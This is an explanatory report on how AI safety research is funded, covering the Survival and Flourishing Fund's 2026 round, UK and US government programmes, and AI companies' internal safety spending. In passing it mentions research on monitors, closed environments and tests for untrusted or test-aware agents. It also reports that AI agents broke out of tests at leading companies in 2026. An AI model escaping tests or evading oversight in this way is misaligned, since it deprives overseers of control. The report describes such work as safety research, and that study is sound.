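The laboratory ends up with $300,000, the course with $200,000 and the institute with $100,000. The course does well even though Ada thinks it is worthless, as SFF intends. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the designers of the process wanted to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Ben directs nothing to the laboratory, although he rates it almost as highly as the course, because Ada has already paid for the part he cared about most. This makes it hard to tell what evaluators liked from their grants.

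A committee that averaged the two sets of curves would still give the laboratory $300,000 but would swap the other two amounts, giving the institute $200,000 and the course $100,000. SFF now uses both approaches by adding an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves average everyone's. This gives some weight to projects with broad but moderate support.

The 2025 results include both kinds of support. PIBBSS, a research group that studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, received a recommendation of $1,014,000, all but $12,000 of it from evaluators in one of the round's three tracks. FAR.AI received $919,000, including $676,000 from the artificial evaluator.

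Evaluators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, Ada could pretend to care mainly about the policy institute and put her first three slices there. Ben would then give his second slice to the laboratory, and Ada could add her last one. By her real curves, she would get 33 points of value instead of 31. In practice, the evaluators discuss their curves, and a funder who suspects a bluff can lower that evaluator's weight.

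In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began offering matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted them got a boost in the software that calculates SFF's funding recommendations, to reflect the outside money they would bring in. Matching pledges made up $9.71 million, or 28%, of the $34.33 million recommended that year.

### The 2026 round

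The main 2026 round produced recommendations for 115 grants totaling $63.13 million, compared with an estimate of $14–28 million. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million, which alone exceeds the estimate, and Dustin Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million.

No main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019 has come in below its estimated range, and most have come in above it, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its totals for 2025 and 2026. The larger totals are good news for applicants, but the cautious forecasts make budgeting difficult, because a group that expects a share of $20 million would plan its year differently from one that expects a share of $60 million.

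The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round had a Main Track with six evaluators, and Fairness and Freedom tracks with three each. SFF had expected the Freedom evaluators to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $31.22 million, almost half the round's total and an average of over $10 million per evaluator. The six Main Track evaluators directed $13.49 million in total.

The tracks are a better guide to who chose the recipients than to what the money is for, so these figures don't mean that half the money went to projects about freedom. The software let evaluators choose applicants from any track, and in 2025 they often chose from outside their own. That year the Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million, while applications that aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all evaluators combined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of human extinction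 from AI, got almost all of its $1.6 million from Freedom evaluators.

### What went wrong

One of the 2026 evaluators published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*, while the round was still under way. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. The software was full of bugs. The applications were so long that the evaluator read none of them in full and thought colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Applicants had to wait five months from the deadline for a decision.

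The most serious criticism concerns the curves, on which the whole method depends. One experienced evaluator had drawn every curve as if no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and raised the limit for some applicants after the author objected. Someone in the same round, who thought they might be that evaluator, replied that the limit made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the complaint. Other misunderstandings were subtler, and the author doubted that most evaluators knew how their settings for matching pledges would affect the result.

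SFC's staff corrected several points. Evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but needed to form opinions on only 50. The bug that prevented them from finishing the task affected three proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The staff also defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications. Another commenter, who was used to medical research applications of over 100 pages, found SFF's application easier.

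The corrections do little to address the evaluators' limited time. If each of the twelve evaluators had worked exactly 30 hours, they would have allocated about $175,000 an hour. Even at 100 hours each, the figure would be about $53,000.

SFC caused separate problems by stepping in after the evaluators had made their choices. It can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). It consulted a panel of nine outside organisations on 30–35 disputed proposals. SFC first said the panel could approve or veto grants, then said that description was mistaken and the panel only gave advice.

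In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Manifund reports that he also admitted SFC did not go ahead with some grants that evaluators had recommended. One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore get a project through the software, but SFC may still decide not to fund it.

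The panel also has a possible conflict of interest. SFC chose organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding, and preferred those active in the same area as the disputed grants. Three of the four named members, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received SFF recommendations in 2025. They were in effect commenting on groups that compete with them for money. SFC shares each member's opinions only with its staff and the funders, which it says lets members speak freely.

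Funders can withdraw a recommendation after announcing it. On 3 October, three days after publishing the results, SFF withdrew its recommendation for the independent researcher John Wentworth because of public statements that it found objectionable. He kept an earlier, faster grant that he had already received.

### Faster grants

That earlier payment was a Speculation Grant, which SFF makes outside its main timetable. Any one of its roughly 40 regrantors, called Speculators, can approve an application. Most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month, and charities usually receive the money about 20 business days after approval, though checks can add one to three months (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026).

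A Speculation Grant also guarantees that evaluators will consider the applicant in the main round. Over 95% of the applications they assessed in past rounds had one, so the quick decision on these grants largely determines which applicants they evaluate in the slower main round.

In 2025, Speculators had paid about $6.7 million to organisations that the main round later recommended, and about 9% of that money exceeded what the evaluators thought those organisations should get. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had a Speculation Grant of $235,000 but a final recommendation of only $85,000. The low 9% figure is mildly reassuring about quick decisions, but it leaves out organisations that the main round rejected. Speculators also have a reason to predict what the evaluators will like, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges would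 be.

Manifund's digest gives the terms of several other routes.

| Route | Time to a decision | What the applicant submits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF main round | About five months after the deadline | A long form | Twelve evaluators and two funders |
| Speculation Grants | Usually a few weeks to a month | The same form | Any one of about 40 Speculators |
| Lightcone Commons | About two months planned for the first round | A form, or an application imported from another funder | Fifteen evaluators and the donors |
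| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 5 days on average | A form that takes about 15 minutes | BlueDot |
| Manifund | Sometimes days | A public proposal | Individual regrantors and donors |

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, aims to be a faster version of the S-Process. Its evaluators and donors use a similar system, but some people can make grants immediately, which the next round pays back. It charges 5% on top of grants, of which 2% goes to the evaluators. The first round closed in August and was due to produce recommendations around 23 October. By 1 November some applicants had heard the outcome, but it had published no results. Lightcone Commons hopes to move to monthly rounds, which Habryka expected would cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

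BlueDot's Rapid Grants are easier to apply for and carry little risk for the funder. They are worth up to $20,000, so if a project fails completely, the funder loses at most a five-hundredth of Tsimerman's first instalment. BlueDot's larger grants for people changing careers take about 45 minutes to apply for and 12 days to decide. Coefficient handed its own career-change programme over to BlueDot in September 2026. All of BlueDot's listed grants up to 1 November averaged about $7,200.

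Manifund is the most open of these routes, since its proposals and grants are public, including which regrantor supported each project. This helps other donors spot mistakes, but some applicants can't describe sensitive work in public. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, by contrast, has no open application form and about one full-time employee. It can act quickly, but only for people its founder already knows about or finds.

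An open call can waste a lot of applicants' time. The platform grantmaking.ai, which Manifund houses, had $1 million to give in its first round and received 581 applications. It funded 33 (6%), with an average grant of about $30,000. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed applications got nothing. SFF's main round funded more than half of its roughly 200 proposals, but the Speculators had already filtered them.

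Small applicants also lost a source of money in August 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Since 2017 it had mainly made grants of $10,000–150,000, and until 2024 it made 100–200 of them a year. Its public database lists only 20 for 2025. The departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit firms and work close to policy. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and a stated response time of six to eight weeks.

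The closure matters most to researchers who work alone. SFF won't recommend a grant to an individual unless a registered organisation agrees to act as a fiscal sponsor and receive the money on their behalf. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund can fund individuals, but each gives far less than SFF.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

In May 2026 Muehlhauser argued that the main thing holding back AI safety funding was a shortage of people to investigate grants. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

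Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was not convinced. He listed five established organisations that he thought could make good use of another $10 million, including the AI testing groups METR and Apollo. He also pointed to SFF, whose temporary evaluators spend a month or two moving millions of dollars to organisations like these. He has sometimes been one of those evaluators, including that year, according to his *Open Thread 428*. He argued that if this is easy to do well, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it is hard, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

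Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might lack money. It might want to depend less on Coefficient, whose money is easier to get than other donors'. The extra work might do some good but fall below Coefficient's bar. Or Coefficient might have funded the group recently and have no time to check whether it now needed more. He doubted some of SFF's choices because of things he knew about them, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have decided differently. He also expected most of the new staff on his team to plan strategy and recruit founders, which takes far more time per dollar than responding to applications.

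Muehlhauser and Alexander both have a point, because they are talking about different work. Temporary evaluators could recommend quick top-ups for well-known groups, and Muehlhauser concedes that Coefficient lacks the time to check every one. Alexander's argument gives much less reason to think that part-time evaluators could find a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist yet. More grantmakers also wouldn't help a project that falls below the funding bar.

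Coefficient had the same difficulty when it was called Open Philanthropy. Its grantmaker Peter Favaloro wrote that a lack of staff had limited the technical safety programme too much. But he added that when he and his colleagues looked for the opportunities they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If that is still true, new grantmakers would have to spend much of their time helping to create projects.

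Among small projects, money can be the scarcer resource. The 58 endorsed applications that grantmaking.ai could not fund would have cost about $1.8 million at its average grant size. A Coefficient grantmaker who is supposed to move $30 million in a year would have met only 6% of that target by making all 58 grants. Such a grantmaker can sensibly leave small grants to others, but someone then has to fund those others adequately.

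They also disagreed about whom Coefficient would hire. Alexander had understood from a colleague of Muehlhauser's that it needed people with about six years' experience. If so, a general appeal would waste many applicants' time. Muehlhauser replied that his team had hired several people straight from university, but could hire only a limited number before it needed more managers. A reader pointed out that those recruits had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. In September Coefficient still described staff time as its main constraint, but according to Manifund, its careers page listed no open roles by 15 October.

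### Checking the results

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) generally does not follow what its grantees do after a grant. It says it has no reporting requirements of its own, though the charity that pays the money may ask for reports. SFF brings in new evaluators for each annual round, so different people can reconsider rejected applicants, but nobody is responsible for tracking an organisation from year to year. It gives feedback only to applicants it has recommended.

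Coefficient relies more on experience with the same grantees. Its staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and organisations share unpublished information with them. Renewals give some idea of how staff judge a grantee. In 2026 they recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what it had received from Coefficient over the previous four years. This is strong evidence that Coefficient is pleased with Epoch, but weaker evidence that the first grants were wise, because Coefficient is judging its own choices.

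Hazell claims that grantmakers such as Coefficient have a strong record of starting valuable organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. He has worked there as a grantmaker and was writing to attract more people to the job. Testing the claim would require knowing what the founders would have done without the grant, and whether another funder would have supported them.

Some funders count later fundraising as a sign of success. Halcyon Futures says that the organisations and companies it helped launch have raised $500 million from others. BlueDot reports over $10 million in outside funding for 50 participants in its week-long incubator. These figures are useful because they show that other funders liked the projects too. But those funders often share the same information and assumptions, and a project can raise a lot of money without making AI safer.

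Hits-based giving makes it harder to judge a funder by its results. If a funder makes 20 independent grants, each with a 5% chance of a major success, there is a 36% chance that none of them succeeds. A funder with good judgement could therefore have a run of failures through bad luck. To assess that judgement, reviewers would need a long list of grants and the grantmaker's estimate, recorded at the time, of each one's chance of success.

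The Corrigibility Research Fund avoids some of this guesswork by paying for work that already exists, which it can read before it pays. It supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, and by the end of September 2026 it had awarded $75,000 in retroactive prizes. But researchers have to support themselves until they are paid, so prizes suit people with savings or another job better than they suit a new organisation.

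Public reviews of past grants tend to arrive late or cover little time. The Long-Term Future Fund's last narrative report covered May 2023 to March 2024. The fund's successor has promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026. The organisers of grantmaking.ai published a retrospective in August 2026, a month after their round closed, when most of the funded work had probably not yet produced results.

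In *SFF is very suboptimal*, the evaluator who complained about the 2026 round judged that SFF's decisions probably achieved more than half the value that a better process could have got from the same budget, and that SFF did substantial good compared with having no such fund. This was one insider's guess, based partly on earlier rounds and made before the funders had settled the 2026 grants.

A more systematic review would need some agreement on what counts as success. In October 2026 Alexander asked people who know the field to put a value on each of about 80 AI safety accomplishments, as part of an attempt to model grantmaking and perhaps eventually automate parts of it. He also asked them to predict his own answers in a second survey, so that he could tell real differences in outlook from random noise in their numbers.

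## How do governments fund the research?

Coefficient Giving took twelve days to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. A civil servant could rarely approve a grant that quickly, because a government has to account for its spending to taxpayers and rejected applicants. Governments differ in how much freedom they give the people who choose projects. A research council usually publishes a call and asks outside experts to rank the proposals. An agency set up to fund risky research may hire a programme director to make most of the decisions. Some governments also run institutes whose researchers test AI models and help choose which outside projects get grants.

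The US National Science Foundation (NSF) relies mainly on expert review to choose which proposals to fund. In 2023 it opened a call for proposals, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which Open Philanthropy partly funded. The programme probably accounts for most of the academic funding for that year in McAleese's survey.

NSF also pays for broader work. In 2023 it announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes, on subjects including education and climate change. One of them, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), has $20 million from NSF and the standards agency NIST, and makes small grants of its own. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes the latest five projects funded by TRAILS, one of which will study how to rebuild public trust after an AI system fails.

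### Institute budgets and research grants

DSIT, the UK department for science and technology, allotted UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. Only part of that can go to outside researchers, because the budget also pays for computing, model testing and the institute's own staff, more than 100 of them technical. Adding an institute's whole budget to a list of research grants would therefore inflate the total.

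| Programme | Amount | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | The whole institute |
| Addition to UK AISI, announced October 2026 | £120 million | The institute's testing and research |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Grants to 60 projects, from many funders |
| UK AISI's Challenge Fund | £5 million | Grants of up to £200,000 on AI security |
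| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | A programme that pays outside teams |
| TRAILS | $20 million | A consortium of four universities |
| AI Forge, first cycle | Up to $1.5 million per project | One-year university projects |

The government announced the extra £120 million shortly before its October 2026 Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It did not specify in the announcement what period the money would cover. The money would raise the institute's planned annual budget by half if spread over four years, or triple it for one year if spent all at once.

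Both sums are small compared with the UK's overall support for AI. The research funder UKRI has set aside £1.6 billion for AI between 2026 and 2030, nearly seven times UK AISI's original allocation for those years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's agenda for the project, *Our priority research areas*, sets out two questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if they try to, and the second is how to design systems that do not try. For example, a monitor that stops a coding agent from copying passwords would help with the first, while a training method that produces an agent that never tries to copy them would help with the second.

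To encourage people from outside the field to apply, the institute grouped more detailed questions by academic discipline, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Some subjects got much more detail than others, and UK AISI said this reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on. It also pointed applicants to problem lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Applicants could propose something on none of these lists.

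UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out how it chose:

1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest. Staff checked that they were eligible and judged the idea's relevance, feasibility and originality, its practical use, and the team's ability to deliver it.
2. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their plans with a "research sponsor", an expert assigned to them.
3. A panel that excluded the applicant's own sponsor assessed the full proposal. Each funder in the coalition could also score it by criteria of its own.

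A mathematician with a good idea but no experience of AI safety gets a month of expert help from a sponsor before the final decision, which is more than most foundations offer. The help may also steer proposals towards what the institute's experts already believe. Keeping sponsors off the panel stops them from judging proposals they helped to write, but it doesn't remove this influence.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for grants to research AI alignment. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 reached the second stage and 60 were funded, a success rate of about 7%. The successful applicants came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000.

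The institute gave three projects as examples. In one, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what a designer gains by choosing what an AI system remembers and forgets, which employers can't do with human staff.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many parameter settings can fit the same training data, and it is hard to predict which one a standard optimiser will reach. Their method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers could in principle calculate which outcomes are likely and steer training towards the safer ones. The grant will pay for larger-scale tests, including tests of whether this predictability gives any practical control.

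The third example is LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its planned "Scientist AI" has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checker to have as little drive to act in the world as possible.

Bengio is also one of the project's expert advisers, who guide its direction and research focus, according to UK AISI. Another adviser is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. The institute describes the advisers separately from the reviewers and moderation board that assessed proposals, so Bengio may have had no say in LawZero's grant. But the field is small, and most of its experts either want the money or work with someone who does. A public fund therefore has the same trouble finding independent experts as the Survival and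 Flourishing Fund had with its advisory panel.

### When AI companies pay into a public fund

OpenAI and Amazon together could account for 39% of the £27 million pool, if that total includes Amazon's computing credits. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian and Australian governments, and several philanthropic funders. Manifund found no published figure for the contribution from another backer, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the pool is public money.

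The best argument for taking the companies' money is that it paid for more projects than the government would have funded alone, while a public body ran the process. OpenAI therefore cannot simply hire the people who agree with it. OpenAI probably also had no part in writing the call for proposals, since UK AISI named the company as a new partner on the day it announced the awards. Anthropic was already a partner at the launch.

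The rules still give companies some room for influence. A funder may score applications by its own criteria, and UK AISI warns that other funders may attach different terms to their grants. It is unclear from the published procedure whether a company can decline to fund a project that might embarrass it. If it can, the effect on the applicant depends on whether another funder pays instead. The criteria also ask applicants to consider how their work fits "industry or regulatory needs", which favours methods that a company could adopt over research on whether it should build a system at all.

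The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has another reason to stay on good terms with these companies. It tests their models before release and advertises "priority access to top models" to people it hopes to hire.

Companies are contributing more to British programmes. The government's new biosecurity initiative has £165 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. At the credits' face value, the companies may be contributing more than the government. But they set the price of the credits, and the biosecurity lab will become used to working with their products.

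### ARIA's programme director

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research. Its first five-year budget was £800 million for all subjects, and the government promised it at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030 in the 2025 spending review, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. ARIA's safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million.

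The programme began with a plan for AI systems that prove their work is safe. Engineers would write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity network, and a specification of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then propose a way of running the network, with a proof that it meets the specification. A much simpler program would check the proof. The engineers would have to trust the checker and their own model of the network, but not the AI system. If the model left out something important, such as how the network behaves in a storm, a valid proof would not prevent a blackout.

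ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications such as clinical trials. ARIA also hired six teams from law, economics and the social sciences to study how society could govern such AI systems. It planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine learning part. It funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, due on 1 October 2025, according to ARIA (2025).

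Shortly before that deadline, the programme director, David Dalrymple, told colleagues that he would probably not select anyone. Ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have the necessary skills without a dedicated team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls the agency's chief technology officer asking, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call, and the agency ended the competition.

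A research council would have struggled to do this, because its reviewers would probably have ranked the proposals and funded the best one, even if the whole idea was already out of date. ARIA could put its effort into the mathematical tools instead. But teams that had spent months on their proposals lost the chance to compete because of one well-informed person's forecast. That forecast looks reasonable given how quickly models have improved since, though nobody will find out what the £18 million team would have produced.

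ARIA later dropped a second planned call, for applications in physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and his colleague Nora Ammann took over as director. Under the current call, ARIA pays teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, while a separate team tries to break it. Projects run in eight-week stages, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter.

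After these changes, the £59 million is harder to classify. Software that resists attack protects people from misused AI and might help contain a system that has escaped its operators' control, but much of the work is no longer about making AI systems themselves trustworthy. It is also capabilities research as well as safety research, because it could make AI systems more capable. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their next models on the free tools, and he sees this as an advantage because models that are better at proofs would make the tools more useful.

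### AI Forge

In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control and resistance to attack. In response, DARPA, the defence research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up AI Forge with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models.

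DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that military and intelligence users need more reliable systems than ordinary customers do, and that companies neglect the necessary research because it brings no immediate profit. This is a classic argument for public funding. Eight leading AI companies nevertheless helped choose the research problems at a January 2026 workshop, where they reached a consensus with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Universities will do the research, but DARPA does not mention any among the workshop's participants.

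Much of the resulting agenda would suit an alignment researcher with no interest in defence. One challenge is to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. Another is to design a closed environment for an AI agent on the assumption that the agent cannot be trusted. A third is to develop tests that predict how an agent will behave in use, even if it can tell when someone is testing it.

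AI Forge's selection process is more like a start-up contest than peer review. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge. A Governing Council invites some teams to pitch, then picks the winners, who have twelve months to produce something they can demonstrate. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, handles the paperwork and contracts. The first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million, including overhead but not cloud computing. Grantees should release their results under open-source licences.

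AI Forge allows each university to submit only one abstract per cycle. This spreads the chances across the country, but a university with several strong safety groups must first choose among them, by whatever rules it sets. By August 2026 the programme had 129 participating institutions but no active projects, and a second call had a deadline of 6 November 2026. It is therefore too early to tell whether a year is long enough for this kind of research.

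DARPA's *AI Forge* promises companies greater credibility in national security, a chance to shape how officials will verify AI systems, and help from leading academics. If the research succeeds, the companies can use it for free in products they sell to the government. Taxpayers may still get good value, because reliable systems are worth having whoever builds them, but the arrangement weakens the claim that industry had no commercial reason to pay for the research.

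### How politics steers the money

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June, the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Canada and Australia, which both contribute to the Alignment Project, have kept "safety" in their institutes' names.

Public funding for alignment continued after the name changes. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project five months after its renaming, and AI Forge covers many of the same problems. The reasons officials give for the spending have changed more, and the topics at the edges of the field have changed with them. When NSF announced TRAILS in 2023, it cited ethics, human rights and communities "whose voices have been marginalized". In its 2026 agenda, DARPA cites warfighting and American dominance in AI. Eleven of AI Forge's thirteen government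 sponsors are defence or intelligence bodies. A researcher who studies deceptive models can describe the work in either agency's terms, but one who studies unfair decisions about welfare claims would find it much harder to use DARPA's. TRAILS still operates, so the older priorities survive in grants made before the change.

British ministers also present safety as a way to get more people to use AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that UK AISI's £240 million came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading the technology. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that the institute's Challenge Fund was meant to protect critical systems, raise public confidence and lead to wider adoption. A fund meant to widen adoption has more reason to pay for fixing faults in AI products than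 for research that might conclude that some products should not be on sale.

Governments spend quickly after visible incidents. In 2026, AI agents broke out of tests at leading companies, and models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The October Budget then included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the AI security package at over £415 million, with 29% for UK AISI and the rest for biosecurity and cyber defence. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for more money for UK AISI.

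### Strengths and weaknesses of public money

Applicants to the Alignment Project could read the criteria, timetable and standard contract in advance. DSIT also publishes planned budgets up to 2029/30 and explains changes in its spending to Parliament each year. But Parliament can scrutinise total spending better than individual grants. An MP can ask why UK AISI's budget is flat, but will seldom know whether a grant for a new optimiser was a good idea.

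These programmes only partly deserve the reputation public calls have for being slow. UK AISI planned to make decisions eight to ten weeks after the first deadline but announced the results after about five months, which is as long as applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund waited in 2026. None of these programmes makes small, fast grants like BlueDot's. Payment in arrears is a more serious obstacle for a small group without savings, although UK AISI may pay one instalment early in exceptional cases.

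Eligibility rules vary widely. The Alignment Project accepted universities, companies, nonprofits and independent teams from anywhere in the world. Only US universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project, and the person in charge must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Other foreign researchers may take part after a security check. Independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which helped develop the field of AI control, can join only as a university's partner. DARPA's rules give sensitive work some protection, but they exclude some of the people who know most about the subject.

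Multi-year budgets make planning easier. DSIT's October 2025 allocations were its first since 2022 to cover more than one year, according to *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) by CaSE, a group that campaigns for science funding. But the allocations are still only plans, and a British general election is due by August 2029, before the last of those budget years ends. AI Forge depends on the action plan of an administration whose term ends in January 2029. A doctoral student who starts in 2026 could easily still be studying after both governments have left office.

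Programmes can also stop without an election. In February 2026 UK AISI said applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August it said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the project began, was by then leading Resolution, which had a single philanthropic grant worth about four times the whole Alignment Project.

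## What do AI companies pay for, and on what terms?

Governments that fund alignment research usually publish their budgets and selection criteria, but companies that employ their own safety researchers don't have to. Companies also give cash and computing power to outside researchers, mostly in modest amounts. Far larger sums could come from two funds built on shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, but by late 2026 there was little public sign that this money had reached safety research.

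### Research inside the companies

In-house researchers can study unreleased models, with far more computing than most outsiders could afford. OpenAI made this point in February 2026 when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI added that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". In-house research tends to miss such ideas because executives set the roadmap, and a researcher whose idea doesn't fit it has to persuade them or go elsewhere.

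The best-documented case concerns computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

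Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people who knew the team's work and reported that it never got close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for extra processors. According to the sources, executives routinely turned down the team's requests, even though its total budget was far below 20%. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

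The promise was also vague. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with the bulk in the final year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 without breaking the promise. The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount while the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing in July 2023 and had promised the team 5 units a year. Once the company had 1,000 units, the team's share would be 0.5%. Anyone drafting a law that requires companies to devote a set share of their computing to safety would also have to specify when they must provide it and what total the share is measured against.

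Kahn's sources were anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike had already said much the same in public. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the shortage went back to the team's beginning. The sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to secure the computing the company had publicly promised. Altman was soon reinstated, and Sutskever never returned to work after that.

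OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In a letter later in 2024, it said the 20% had always been for safety work across the whole company, not for one team, and that it was still keeping the commitment. That version of the promise is much easier to keep, because "safety work across the company" could include making current products refuse dangerous requests. It also fits poorly with the original announcement, which made the promise while introducing the Superalignment team. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim without figures on how it divides its computing.

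Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation by describing an approach to safety with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. There are good arguments for this approach, since tests of real models can reveal problems that theorists have not thought of. But the executives made the choice, and about 25 researchers had to move to other teams in the company. Fortune (2024) later listed several more safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including its cofounder John Schulman.

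Former employees could have told outsiders more, but OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged them. The agreements let the company take back former employees' vested shares if they publicly criticised it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, had not known about it, and would fix it, and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares. But the threat alone could have kept people quiet, so the lack of complaints from former staff before May 2024 is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

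Company accounts don't reveal much about safety spending either. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. The reported figures contain no separate line for safety. If safety research were 1% of the 2025 total, it would be $192 million, six times what McAleese estimated for four companies together. At 5%, it would be $959 million, more than philanthropists gave to the whole field that year.

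Anthropic's published figure of about 6% of research computing is better than nothing, but it covers only one week. When the company raised $65 billion in 2026, its stated uses for the money included safety and interpretability research, more computing to meet demand for Claude, and an expansion of its products, Zawya reported. Listing uses this way lets the company present safety to investors as a priority without committing to any particular amount.

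### Grants and computing for outsiders

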